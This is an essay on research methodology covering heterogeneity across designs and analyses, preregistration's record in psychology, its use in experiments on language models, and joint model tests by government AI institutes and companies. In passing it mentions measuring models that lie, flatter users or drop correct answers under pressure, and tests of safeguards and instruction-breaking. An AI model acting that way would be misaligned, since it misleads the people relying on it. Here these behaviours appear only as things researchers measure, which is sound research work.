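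One could argue, as Engzell did about immigration, that medals and cash bonuses are different treatments and deserve separate questions. Huber and colleagues reply that researchers in this field already draw broad conclusions from narrow experiments. One influential study, for example, tested whether markets erode moral values by measuring whether people would accept money to let a mouse die. If a paper states its conclusion broadly, it is fair to test it with any experiment that fits the wording, and authors who want less variation in the results can narrow the claim.

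### Comparing populations, designs and analyses

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared these kinds of variation directly. They collected projects that had varied only the population, only the design or only the analysis, and calculated for each effect

*H* = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²),

where σ is the typical sampling error. *H* is the number by which a researcher should multiply the ordinary standard error to allow for heterogeneity. If *H* is 1 there is none, and if it is 2 the true uncertainty is twice what the paper reports.

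| What varied | Number of estimates | Median *H* | Range of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00–3.91 |
| Design | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92–10.44 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72–12.69 |

An *H* of 2 makes a significant result much weaker evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true and a study has 90% power. A significant result raises that chance to 88.5% if there is no heterogeneity, but only to 49.2% if *H* is 2 and the hypothesis concerns the average across designs and analyses.

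The evidence for ranking analysis above design is weak. All five analysis estimates come from observational data, where analysts have more choices, while the design estimates come from experiments. Removing two outliers from the soccer project cuts its *H* from 12.69 to 2.72. The formula also assumes that estimates are independent, but the teams in a many-analyst study all use the same dataset. *H* grows with sample size, so differences between projects may partly reflect how many people they tested.

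The gap between design and population heterogeneity is more convincing because it also appears in tau, which has a median of 0.23 for design and 0.06 for population. But the design figures come from only two projects, and most of the population figures come from students in Western countries. Critics objected to the narrow range of populations. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al.*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) accepted that such samples may understate how much people differ, but disputed the critics' own estimates.

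### Sampling the space of possible experiments

A many-design study shows that design affects the results but usually not which features are responsible, because the teams' designs differ in dozens of ways at once. In 2024 Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach, integrative experiment design. Researchers first list the dimensions along which experiments on a question can differ, such as the task, the reward and the population. Each combination of values is a possible experiment, and together these experiments form the design space. The researchers run a sample of experiments from across this space, fit a model to the results and use it to predict the results of experiments they have not yet run. They judge theories by the accuracy of these predictions and can next run experiments where the predictions are most uncertain.

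Researchers with the resources for 36 samples could run one experiment 36 times, as in a multi-lab study, or 36 different experiments once each, as in an integrative study. The integrative study estimates the effect less precisely for any one procedure, but it may show what the effect depends on. Huber and colleagues recommend this kind of systematic variation to find out which features drive the differences. Holzmeister and colleagues likewise call for fewer but much larger preregistered studies that vary populations, designs and analyses together.

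The approach has serious difficulties. Researchers can only vary features they have thought of, and the features that Huber and colleagues coded explained very little. The number of possible experiments also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with three options each give 59,049 experiments, so any study must leave nearly all of them untested and rely on its model to predict their results.

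That works only if similar experiments give similar results, and interactions between features can prevent this. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 analyses that differed only in 23 known choices. Those choices fully determined the results, yet a statistical model using them explained only about 16% of the variation. Huber and colleagues attribute the shortfall to hard-to-model interactions between the choices.

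Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExAtlas*, built a system that predicts an experiment's result from a weighted average of earlier experiments with similar treatments and outcomes. It makes no prediction if the earlier experiments are too different. Its predictions had the right direction in 96% of 590 cases, but it found enough similar evidence to make a prediction for only 20% of the experiments in an archive of management and psychology research, and 34% in an education archive. Prediction across a design space can therefore work well where experiments are similar, but most published experiments are not similar enough.

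Another valid objection is that the average over a design space has no clear meaning, because it depends on which experiments the researchers include and how heavily they weight each one. But a conventional study gives all the weight to a single experiment, usually without defending the choice. An explicit list of experiments at least lets critics point out what is missing.

### Consequences for experiments on AI models

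Anyone who tests a language model has to choose a task, the wording of the prompt, how much text the model may produce and what to do when it refuses to answer. Another model often scores free-text answers, and Vaccaro notes that such judges have systematic biases and that their scores can change with the judge's version. A multi-lab study with one shared prompt and scoring rule leaves all of these choices untested.

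When laboratories query the same model snapshot, their participants don't differ, so the design is the main thing left to vary. The estimates by Holzmeister and colleagues concern people, so they cannot establish how large design heterogeneity is for models. In Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, the effect changed direction with the specification, which suggests that design heterogeneity can be very large for models.

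Suppose 20 laboratories each run a test 1,000 times, the model passes about half the time, and the true pass rate varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If all the laboratories use the same prompt, the standard error from sampling is only about 0.35 points, but the result is still uncertain by 10 points as an estimate for the typical prompt. If each laboratory writes its own prompt, that uncertainty falls to about 2.3 points with the same amount of computing.

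*H* and *I*² are also poor measures of heterogeneity here, because model runs are cheap and a laboratory can shrink sampling error almost to nothing by adding more of them. *I*² then approaches 100% even if the prompts differ only trivially, so teams should report tau instead.

Huber and colleagues' procedure would transfer well. Teams would write their tests independently, and the organizers would choose among them at random. They would run the selected tests on the same model snapshots, using both a standard analysis and each team's own. They could also test every model with every design, which is rarely possible with human subjects. This would separate differences between designs from differences between models, and reveal when a prompt that raises a behavior in one model lowers it in another.

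A single laboratory could write a program that generates thousands of prompts, but other teams may contribute designs that it would omit. Breznau and colleagues make this point about simulated analyses, where a set of alternatives built by one team starts from that team's own approach. Rewording a prompt a thousand times tests whether wording affects the results, but not whether another researcher would have measured something else. Huber's teams, for example, variously took moral behavior to mean honesty, generosity or giving to charity. For a claim that models flatter their users, one team might count praise for bad poems and another might count agreement with false statements. The best plan is probably to have many teams supply the basic designs and a program vary the details of each.

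The teams would have to be independent for this to work. If they all adapt the same published test, or ask the same AI system to write their prompts, their designs may be too alike and tau will be too low. They should also share code and raw outputs, not just written instructions, since some economists in Huntington-Klein and Portner's project did not follow a prescribed design even when they were given it.

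## Preregistration: its record in psychology and its use in experiments on AI models

Testing a question with many designs shows how much the answer depends on researchers' choices only if they report every design they ran. Preregistration is psychology's main way to hold researchers to full reporting. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the journal *Cortex* was the first to accept Registered Reports, in 2013, and the Center for Open Science began offering badges for preregistered work a year later. Psychologists have had more than a decade to find out whether preregistration helps.

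### Does preregistration reduce false positives?

The largest difference appears in Registered Reports. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 of them with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% rate of positive results is too high to be believable as a complete record of what psychologists tested. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need an average power of 96% to produce it, and psychology's typical samples gave much less. Suppose half of the hypotheses are true, and the studies have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The share of positive results is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5%, which is close to the figure for Registered Reports. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows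 how many hypotheses are true. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for replications and for ideas they doubt, which would lower the share. The arithmetic supports Scheel and colleagues' suggestion that reduced publication bias or fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap between the two rates.

The evidence on ordinary preregistration, in which no journal commits in advance to publishing the study, is more mixed. Vaccaro cites comparisons in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results. *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (Conway, 2026) cites a comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered, which Conway summarizes as finding no improvement in scientific reporting. After reading the evidence supporters sent in reply to an earlier essay, Conway shifted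 only slightly and still saw preregistration as a minor form of quality control.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret either way. Researchers chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may differ in care and ambition. The comparisons also cover only published articles. A preregistered study with a null result can still go unpublished, so preregistration could stop p-hacking completely without changing the share of positive results in journals. Registered Reports prevent null results from going unpublished, which may be why their record looks so different.

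Some indirect evidence suggests that research practice has improved. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats recently published studies, found no substantial p-hacking in its first 12 replications. The project estimates that 40% of papers had the problem about 15 years earlier. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 12 would be below 1%. But finding none in 12 is compatible with a rate as high as 22%. Researchers also became more open about their data and more aware of p-hacking over the same years, so it is unclear how much preregistration contributed.

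### Departures from the plan

A registered plan constrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the article. Willroth and Atherton (2024) define a deviation as any discrepancy between what authors said they would do and what they did. They stress that many deviations are legitimate, and they offer a standard template for reporting them. A researcher who discovers that a planned test doesn't suit the data should use a better one and report the change, so that readers can judge whether the result influenced it.

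An audit examined 27 studies from articles that earned the Preregistered badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two studies followed their plans completely, and most of the others did not disclose all their changes.

The same journal later worked with the Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of published research, on a much larger project. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 independent teams examined 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible. Each team followed a standard protocol and recorded coding errors, whether the article's authors had preregistered, where they departed from their plan and whether they acknowledged it. The teams also tried to recompute the published results.

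Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset. When they started from the raw data, they could fully reproduce only 28.4% and could not reproduce 37.3% at all. Most of the problems arose in cleaning the data, applying exclusions and constructing variables, which are the steps that a preregistration most needs to specify in advance. If outsiders cannot get from the raw data to the final dataset, they cannot tell whether the authors applied the exclusions they had registered. A plan therefore needs to come with the raw data and the cleaning code. For an experiment on a language model, the equivalents are the model's full answers and the code that scores them.

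### A paper on rigor that lost its own preregistration claim

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, published a many-team paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories each contributed new findings, 16 in total, and then tried to replicate one another's. They used large samples, preregistration and open materials. They reported that 86% of the replication attempts succeeded, and the paper's title presented this as evidence that high replicability is achievable. The Center for Open Science promoted the result in a post called *The Reforms Are Working*.

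Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer soon questioned the paper, and *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, discussed their critique that same month. The paper stated that its authors had preregistered all the confirmatory analyses. A timeline from the University of New South Wales quotes the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who wrote in March 2024 that the registry link led to no such preregistration. The editors had attached a warning to the paper in December 2023, and they later asked Hullman to be a reviewer in their investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), Hullman writes that she accepted out of a sense of duty and spent further time on possible defenses of the paper.

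The journal retracted the article in September 2024. The individual experiments had registered plans, but the analysis across them, which the title's claim depended on, did not. The project had begun as a study of the "decline effect", the tendency of some effects to shrink when researchers repeat an experiment. The retraction notice also listed concerns that the authors had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed that their statement about preregistration was wrong and disputed the other concerns.

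The analysis at issue had not been preregistered, so the retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails. Four laboratories and the journal's reviewers all missed the false statement, and outsiders found it by following a public link, which is a reason to keep registries open and to check them before publication. The case also means that organizers of many-team AI studies need to register the pooled analysis as well as each team's experiment, because the pooled analysis usually produces the headline result.

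Even with a perfect registration, the paper could not have proved much about preregistration itself, because the project combined several reforms and had no comparison group of similar findings produced without them.

### Weak theory

Some critics think that preregistration doesn't fix the underlying problem of vague theories. A precise theory already determines what to measure and what should happen, so writing this down adds little. If the theory is vague, the researcher registers one arbitrary test out of many. For example, "Language models become less honest under pressure" leaves open which models, what sort of pressure and what counts as dishonesty. A registered experiment on one version of the claim may succeed and still reveal little about the others. The 45 experiments on competition and moral behavior that Huber and colleagues ran support this point. Their effects varied widely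 even under one standard analysis, and registering any one of them would not have made it representative of the rest.

Defenders of preregistration can reply that it has the narrower purpose of letting readers distinguish a prediction that could have failed from an explanation found afterwards. This matters more when a theory is vague, because the researcher has more freedom to pick a test after seeing the results. Writing a plan can also expose vagueness, since a researcher who has to name a result that would count against the claim may find that no result would.

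The two positions are compatible. Preregistration limits the selection of results, but only better theory or a wider range of designs can establish how far a result generalizes. The second point matters for AI research because most claims about model behavior have very little theory behind them.

Researchers have questioned the argument that scientists need preregistration to protect them from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that they had expected it. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* discusses work by Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026), who say that the field took this bias for granted. But even if scientists remembered their predictions perfectly, readers would still need a record of them, because they have no other way to know what the scientists expected.

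### The arithmetic of searching

Twenty independent tests of an effect that does not exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive at the 5% level, but tests of the same data are rarely independent. Removing one outlier usually changes an estimate only slightly, so if an analysis finds nothing with the outlier included, it will probably find nothing without it. If all 20 tests are effectively identical, the chance of a false positive stays at 5%. If they amount to five independent tests, each run in four trivially different ways, it is 23%. If the 20 test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 42%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 16%, which is still about three times the nominal 5%.

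This calculation assumes that tries differ only through sampling error, which is often wrong in experiments on language models. Runs are so cheap that a researcher can remove nearly all the sampling error, but real differences between prompts remain. Suppose a treatment has no effect on average across reasonable prompts, but its true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, about 85% of prompts will show a statistically significant effect, half in each direction. A researcher hoping for a positive effect has a 42% chance of finding one with the first prompt and an 81% chance within three unrelated prompts.

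Each of these results would correctly describe its own prompt, but it would be a mistake to present any of them as a fact about the model. Registering a single prompt in advance prevents the researcher from choosing the direction of the effect, but still leaves an 85% chance of a significant result that doesn't generalize. To prevent that, researchers have to register a set of prompts and include the variation between them (tau) in the uncertainty.

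### The choices in an experiment on AI agents

Vaccaro's paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that can influence an experiment on AI agents. Three groups cover experimental design, statistical analysis and reporting, and would be familiar to any psychologist. Most of the choices in the other four have no close equivalent in research on people.

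| Group | Choices | Example of steering |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Family, version, sampling settings, computing allowed per answer, extra training | Changing to another version after seeing the first results |
| The agent's surroundings | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing of requests | Adding tools until the expected behavior appears |
| The prompt | Wording, worked examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions | Rephrasing until the model gives the expected answer |
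| The handling of answers | Scoring rules, refusals, validity checks, retries | Repeating only the runs that hurt the hypothesis |

The way researchers count refusals can greatly change a result. Suppose they run a model 100 times on a task in which it might lie. It lies in 20 runs, tells the truth in 30 and refuses to answer in 50. The lying rate is 40% if the researchers exclude refusals and 20% if they count refusals as honest behavior. If they repeat each refused request until the model answers, the rate could differ from both. All three rules are defensible, so the researchers should choose one before they see the counts.

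The amount of computation allowed per answer is easier to overlook. A model with room for a long chain of reasoning may use a different strategy than it would under a tight limit. If one condition of an experiment gets a higher limit, the difference between conditions may be due to the limit rather than the treatment.

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually vulnerable because they combine many open choices with a very low cost per run. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but they have fixed questions and standard scores. The versions of an agent experiment that researchers discard do not appear in the published paper.

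### An anchoring effect in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows how much these choices can matter. It crossed nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with

- three system prompts, one giving the model a human-like persona, one offering an incentive and one adding nothing;
- three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer;
- three ways of delivering the anchor: asking for a comparison with it, embedding it in the question or mentioning it incidentally;
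- five estimation questions; and
- two rules for outliers.

Every combination was one specification, and 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 makes 2,430.

Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each specification. In its usual form, the index is the difference between the estimates given after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. If the anchors are 100 and 200 and the typical estimates are 130 and 170, the index is 0.4. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, which is stronger anchoring than people normally show.

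Vaccaro points out that a selective researcher could even present the result as a robustness check by reporting that three models from different families all show human-like anchoring. Nine models can form 84 sets of three, so a researcher who has tested all nine has many chances to find three that agree.

Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real. It is unclear how often defensible specifications would lead to opposite conclusions in practice. The most extreme of the 2,430 estimates partly reflect chance, so the range overstates how much the true effects vary. Some of the variation also comes from differences between the nine models, which are themselves findings. If one model shows anchoring and another does not, the researcher should report both results, and a preregistration that names both models commits the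 researcher to doing so.

### Vaccaro's template

As a remedy, Vaccaro proposes a preregistration form for these experiments. Researchers enter the exact model version, the sampling settings, the limits on computing and retries, and the date of access. For an open-weight model, they also give a digital fingerprint of the model file and state whether they compressed it. They copy in every prompt word for word, including system instructions and worked examples, because a paraphrase can hide a change that matters.

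Researchers then state on the form which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. For the tests, they name the main outcome, the statistical method and the rule for interpreting it. They also decide how to treat refusals and malformed answers. If another model will score the answers, they specify its version and instructions. Anyone planning a robustness check must list every prompt, model and setting beforehand and report the results from all of them.

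Researchers who need to adjust a study as it proceeds can register the rule for doing so. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. Finally, the researchers say what they will share and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

In the most distinctive field, on pilot testing, researchers must disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Current norms don't require this. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, observe that researchers who use language models aren't expected to report every prompt they tried and aren't used to doing so. Their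 analysis of three datasets shows that the choice of model for labeling texts can reverse the sign of a later statistical result.

Disclosing pilots matters more in experiments on models than in experiments on people. When psychologists pick the most promising of several pilot studies and repeat it with new participants, a result that was due to chance tends to disappear. With a model, a researcher might try 15 prompts and find that only one produces the expected behavior. The effect may be real for that prompt, in which case it will reappear in every later run on the same snapshot. If the researcher then preregistered a study using that prompt, the confirmatory test would succeed, and readers would not know that the other 14 prompts had failed unless the researcher reported them.

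A dishonest researcher could still run the whole experiment, register it and run it again. Vaccaro accepts this but argues that a public record makes lying riskier and easier to detect, especially when researchers also share their raw outputs. Payment records and ethics approvals would help to establish when a study of people began, but an experiment on a model may leave only a bill. Thomas and colleagues registered tests of models that did not yet exist, which is more secure because nobody could have piloted on those models.

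A preregistered plan can also be useful when it fails, as an early study of an AI model shows. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) preregistered replications of 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, using about 1,000 runs of GPT-3.5 in place of participants in each. They could not carry out six of the planned analyses because nearly every run gave the same answer, which they had not anticipated. GPT-3.5 showed three of the other eight original effects.

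Because the plan was public, readers could see that the study covered 14 experiments, not eight. Park and colleagues labeled their follow-up tests as exploratory. In one of them, the model identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, and as liberal in 99.3% when the answer options appeared in reverse order. A staged plan of the kind Vaccaro suggests could have included a rule for identical answers, but only if the researchers had anticipated them.

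### When a run costs a dollar

The best-known objection to preregistering experiments on AI models came before Vaccaro's proposal. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used GPT-3 in place of people in classic economics experiments, which together cost about $50. Horton argued that registries work for ordinary experiments because each one has a substantial fixed cost. When an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Horton preferred a norm of "push button" reproducibility, under which anyone could copy the code, enter their own access key and rerun the experiment, even with slightly different wording.

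Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying many specifications. At Horton's prices, 20 tries would cost $20 and take ten minutes. All 2,430 anchoring specifications would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours if run one after another. Vaccaro also compares this with meta-analysis, where reanalyzing the literature costs almost nothing and researchers still widely endorse registering their plans. Their endorsement doesn't show that registration has made meta-analyses more accurate.

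Horton has since partly changed his position. In the February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning no longer make the $1 argument, and they acknowledge that researchers can easily try many prompts and report only the favorable ones. As remedies, they propose publishing all the code and showing results under many variations of the prompt. For an experiment on whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, they translated the prompt into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten alternative scenarios and ten "adversarial" ones intended to change the answers. They report that the effects held across these variations.

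This is much better evidence than a single prompt. But because the researchers chose the variations, readers still have to trust that they reported every set they ran. Registering a short list of the variations in advance would let readers check this, and would take very little extra work.

The purpose of an experiment also affects how much registration matters. Horton and colleagues use models to generate ideas about people, and say that studies of people must still confirm the results. A false lead then wastes some time and a follow-up study. When the claim is about the model itself, for example that it deceives its users, there may be no such check, and companies or governments may act on the finding directly.

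### Whether open code is enough

Many machine-learning researchers already publish their code. Vaccaro disagrees with those who think this makes preregistration unnecessary, because open code lets others reproduce the final version of an experiment but doesn't reveal the earlier versions. Someone who reruns the code for the most favorable of 2,430 anchoring specifications will get the same favorable result.

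Cheap reruns are a powerful check when critics change the specification. If the published specification is among the most favorable 5% of reasonable specifications, a critic who runs ten others chosen at random will almost certainly find weaker results, for about $10 and five minutes of computing. In this respect, experiments on models are far easier to correct than experiments on people, and Vaccaro's paper gives this advantage too little weight.

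Vaccaro expects that reviewers with tight deadlines and researchers with limited budgets will seldom test other specifications, and experience so far supports this. Checking 64 psychology articles took a coordinated project with 67 teams, and Second Look Research found that published AI safety code was often incomplete or did not match the paper. AI coding agents could take over much of this work, which would weaken Vaccaro's argument about the burden on reviewers. But they would not settle which alternatives are reasonable, and the original authors can always object that a critic's prompts were poor, unless those prompts fall within a range the authors registered as acceptable beforehand. Reruns also require access to the original model, which providers may change or withdraw.

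Vaccaro considers three other objections. The first is that preregistration favors significance tests over prediction and estimation, but researchers can register a forecast and its scoring rule just as easily. The second is that fixed plans would discourage chance discoveries, but Vaccaro's proposal lets researchers explore as much as they like, as long as they label the results as exploratory. The third and hardest is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro concedes this and recommends registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining them. The arithmetic of varying prompts supports the same approach.

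Open code and preregistration protect against different failures. Open code lets others find errors and try alternatives, while a registered plan lets them compare the reported results with what the researchers planned. Open code and a good range of prompts are probably enough for a quick exploratory study, but a study whose claims others will rely on should also be preregistered.

### Freezing the plan before scoring

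*Strangers to Themselves*, a study from September 2026, shows that researchers running behavioral experiments can often create an equivalent of the held-out test set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep aside for a final evaluation. Vaccaro remarks that behavioral experiments have no such equivalent. The study tested whether language models can predict their own behavior, using nine evaluations and 15 prediction methods. In one evaluation, the models had to predict, for each of many school and university subjects, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed.

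The researchers divided the conditions of each evaluation, such as those subjects, into a development pool and a test set. Using six small models, they tried different prompts and settings on the development pool and kept the best configuration for each method. They then applied these configurations unchanged to the most advanced models. They fixed their claims before looking at the test results and scored the test set only once.

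The models' descriptions of themselves correlated at just 0.04 with their behavior. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but asking them how AI agents in general would behave gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.28. These weak results are more convincing because the search on the development pool gave each method a chance at a favorable prompt before the final test.

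Because the experiments cost little, the researchers can search as widely as they want on one part of the data and confirm the result on another, which few psychologists could afford to do with people. But the development and test conditions come from the same evaluations, so a flawed question format would affect both. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping one of the nine evaluations, on harmful behavior by agents, out of the tuning.

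A frozen test set also leaves no public record of when the researchers froze it, unless they file their settings in a registry. A many-team study could make the order of events easier to verify. One team would write the test conditions and share them only after the other teams had registered their prompts, scoring rules and predictions.

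## Capability tests run jointly by several institutions

A second team that builds the same test independently can often find faults in the software that runs and scores it, which a registered plan can't reveal. Government AI institutes have tried this with language models since 2024, and their joint exercises are the closest existing counterpart to a multi-lab study for claims about what models can do.

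The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Three institutes and one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot from October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes accepted this because they wanted to compare procedures.

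For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long that text could be. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK score of 94.8%.

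More than 60% of the mistakes Singapore first recorded came from the test set-up rather than the model's arithmetic. The correction was about ten times the sampling error, so if Singapore had worked alone, it could have published a precise but wrong number.

However, the agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than it looks. The teams searched for faults because their scores disagreed, and they would have had no reason to search for a fault that all three shared. Joint tests should therefore report each team's first score as well as the corrected one, as the pilot did for Singapore.

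On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. It scored 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and recall, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, which gave basic instructions. The prompts differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which change helped. But the 9.4-point spread was more than 20 times the sampling error, which fits the earlier evidence that design matters more than the choice of laboratory.

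The institutes concluded that small differences in method can have a large impact. They also discussed preregistering later tests and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Dividing the work or repeating it

As the exercises grew, the institutes mostly divided the work among themselves. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while the other institutes helped translate over 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages they knew. Only Australia and Japan also ran their own tests, in one language each.

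This arrangement supplied skills that few institutes have alone, such as fluency in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. It provided much less replication, because the main results came from a single run per language and most languages had few annotators. The exercise also showed that a shared question can mean different things at different sites. One prompt was about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested misuse there.

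*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the next exercise, which covered AI agents. In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on two sets of puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle with the same sampling temperature and computing limit. Each institute then varied different settings.

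The choice of puzzle set affected success far more than any setting did. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that these changes make little difference, because the institutes had time to test just two alternative prompts and two tool removals, and the margins of error were wide.

The report also contradicts itself. In its statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F almost unchanged, but its list of key findings reverses the two models. The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the error. Dozens of people contributed to the exercise, so even large collaborations evidently need to assign someone to check the conclusions against the results.

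Some official tests were joint in an even looser sense. The US and UK institutes described their 2024 evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as joint, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes them as running "separate but complementary tests." This approach tests more capabilities but provides little check on either institute's results.

### The same scenarios in two pipelines

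The best comparison so far is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026), which reports how the Singapore and Korean institutes tested whether agents can do office work without exposing sensitive data. In one task, an agent had to send meeting notes to a partner company without revealing that its own company was considering suing that partner.

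Each institute wrote six scenarios. Both then ran all 12 on the same three models, ten times each, with the same scoring criteria but independently built software. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for doing the task correctly and handling the data safely.

| Scenarios from | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
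| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce results with separate pipelines, but five of the six pairs in the table differ by less than five points. The sixth, for Model B, differs by 23 points. Chance may explain part of this gap, since it is the largest of the six. The all-or-nothing measure also magnifies it. Model B met 91.3% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 85.6% in Korea's.

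Similar totals can hide other disagreements. On the Korean scenarios, Model C met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore and 74.2% in Korea. Singapore had excluded eight of Model C's 60 runs because they reached a step limit. Korea defined its limit differently, and none of its runs reached it. If Singapore had counted those eight runs as complete failures, its figure would have been 79.0%, closing about two thirds of the gap. A preregistered rule for unfinished runs would have prevented this ambiguity, but the institutes would still have disagreed on whether Model A or Model B was more often correct on these scenarios.

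The two pipelines were not fully independent either. Both institutes used the same additional model to play the human user and to score the runs, so any bias in its judgments affected both sets of results. Automated judges make many errors on such tasks. In the earlier agent exercise, two judge models disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

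### When two companies tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, and Anthropic published its results separately. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests mainly concerned how models tend to behave, such as whether they invent facts, rather than the limits of their ability.

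Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other access to their models, but only the team that designed each test ran it. A replication would have required Anthropic to rebuild OpenAI's tests and run them on the same models, or vice versa.

OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, since it knew its own models much better. In one test, it replayed conversations its staff had written to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. This probably favors other companies' models, so Claude's slightly better score is hard to interpret. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. Which company's models did better depends on how much a refusal should count against a model.

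OpenAI does not mention a joint plan fixed in advance. It used existing tests with few changes, which gave it less opportunity to tailor them to the exercise, but each company still chose which tests to run. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results appeared on August 27, so the results covered its previous generation of models.

### Benchmarks written by crowds

Some benchmarks have had far more contributors than any of these exercises. BIG-bench, published in 2022, contained 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors.

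Like a many-design study, these projects use a large group to think of questions that a single team would miss. But the contributors write questions rather than test a stated hypothesis. The organizers or the model developers run the tests, often with their own prompts and tools, and nobody is required to repeat them.

How organizers select questions also affects what a score means. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, so the low scores at its release were partly a product of the selection and did not show how models would do on expert questions in general. Errors in the answer key are another problem. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers, although the organizers' own review gave a lower figure.

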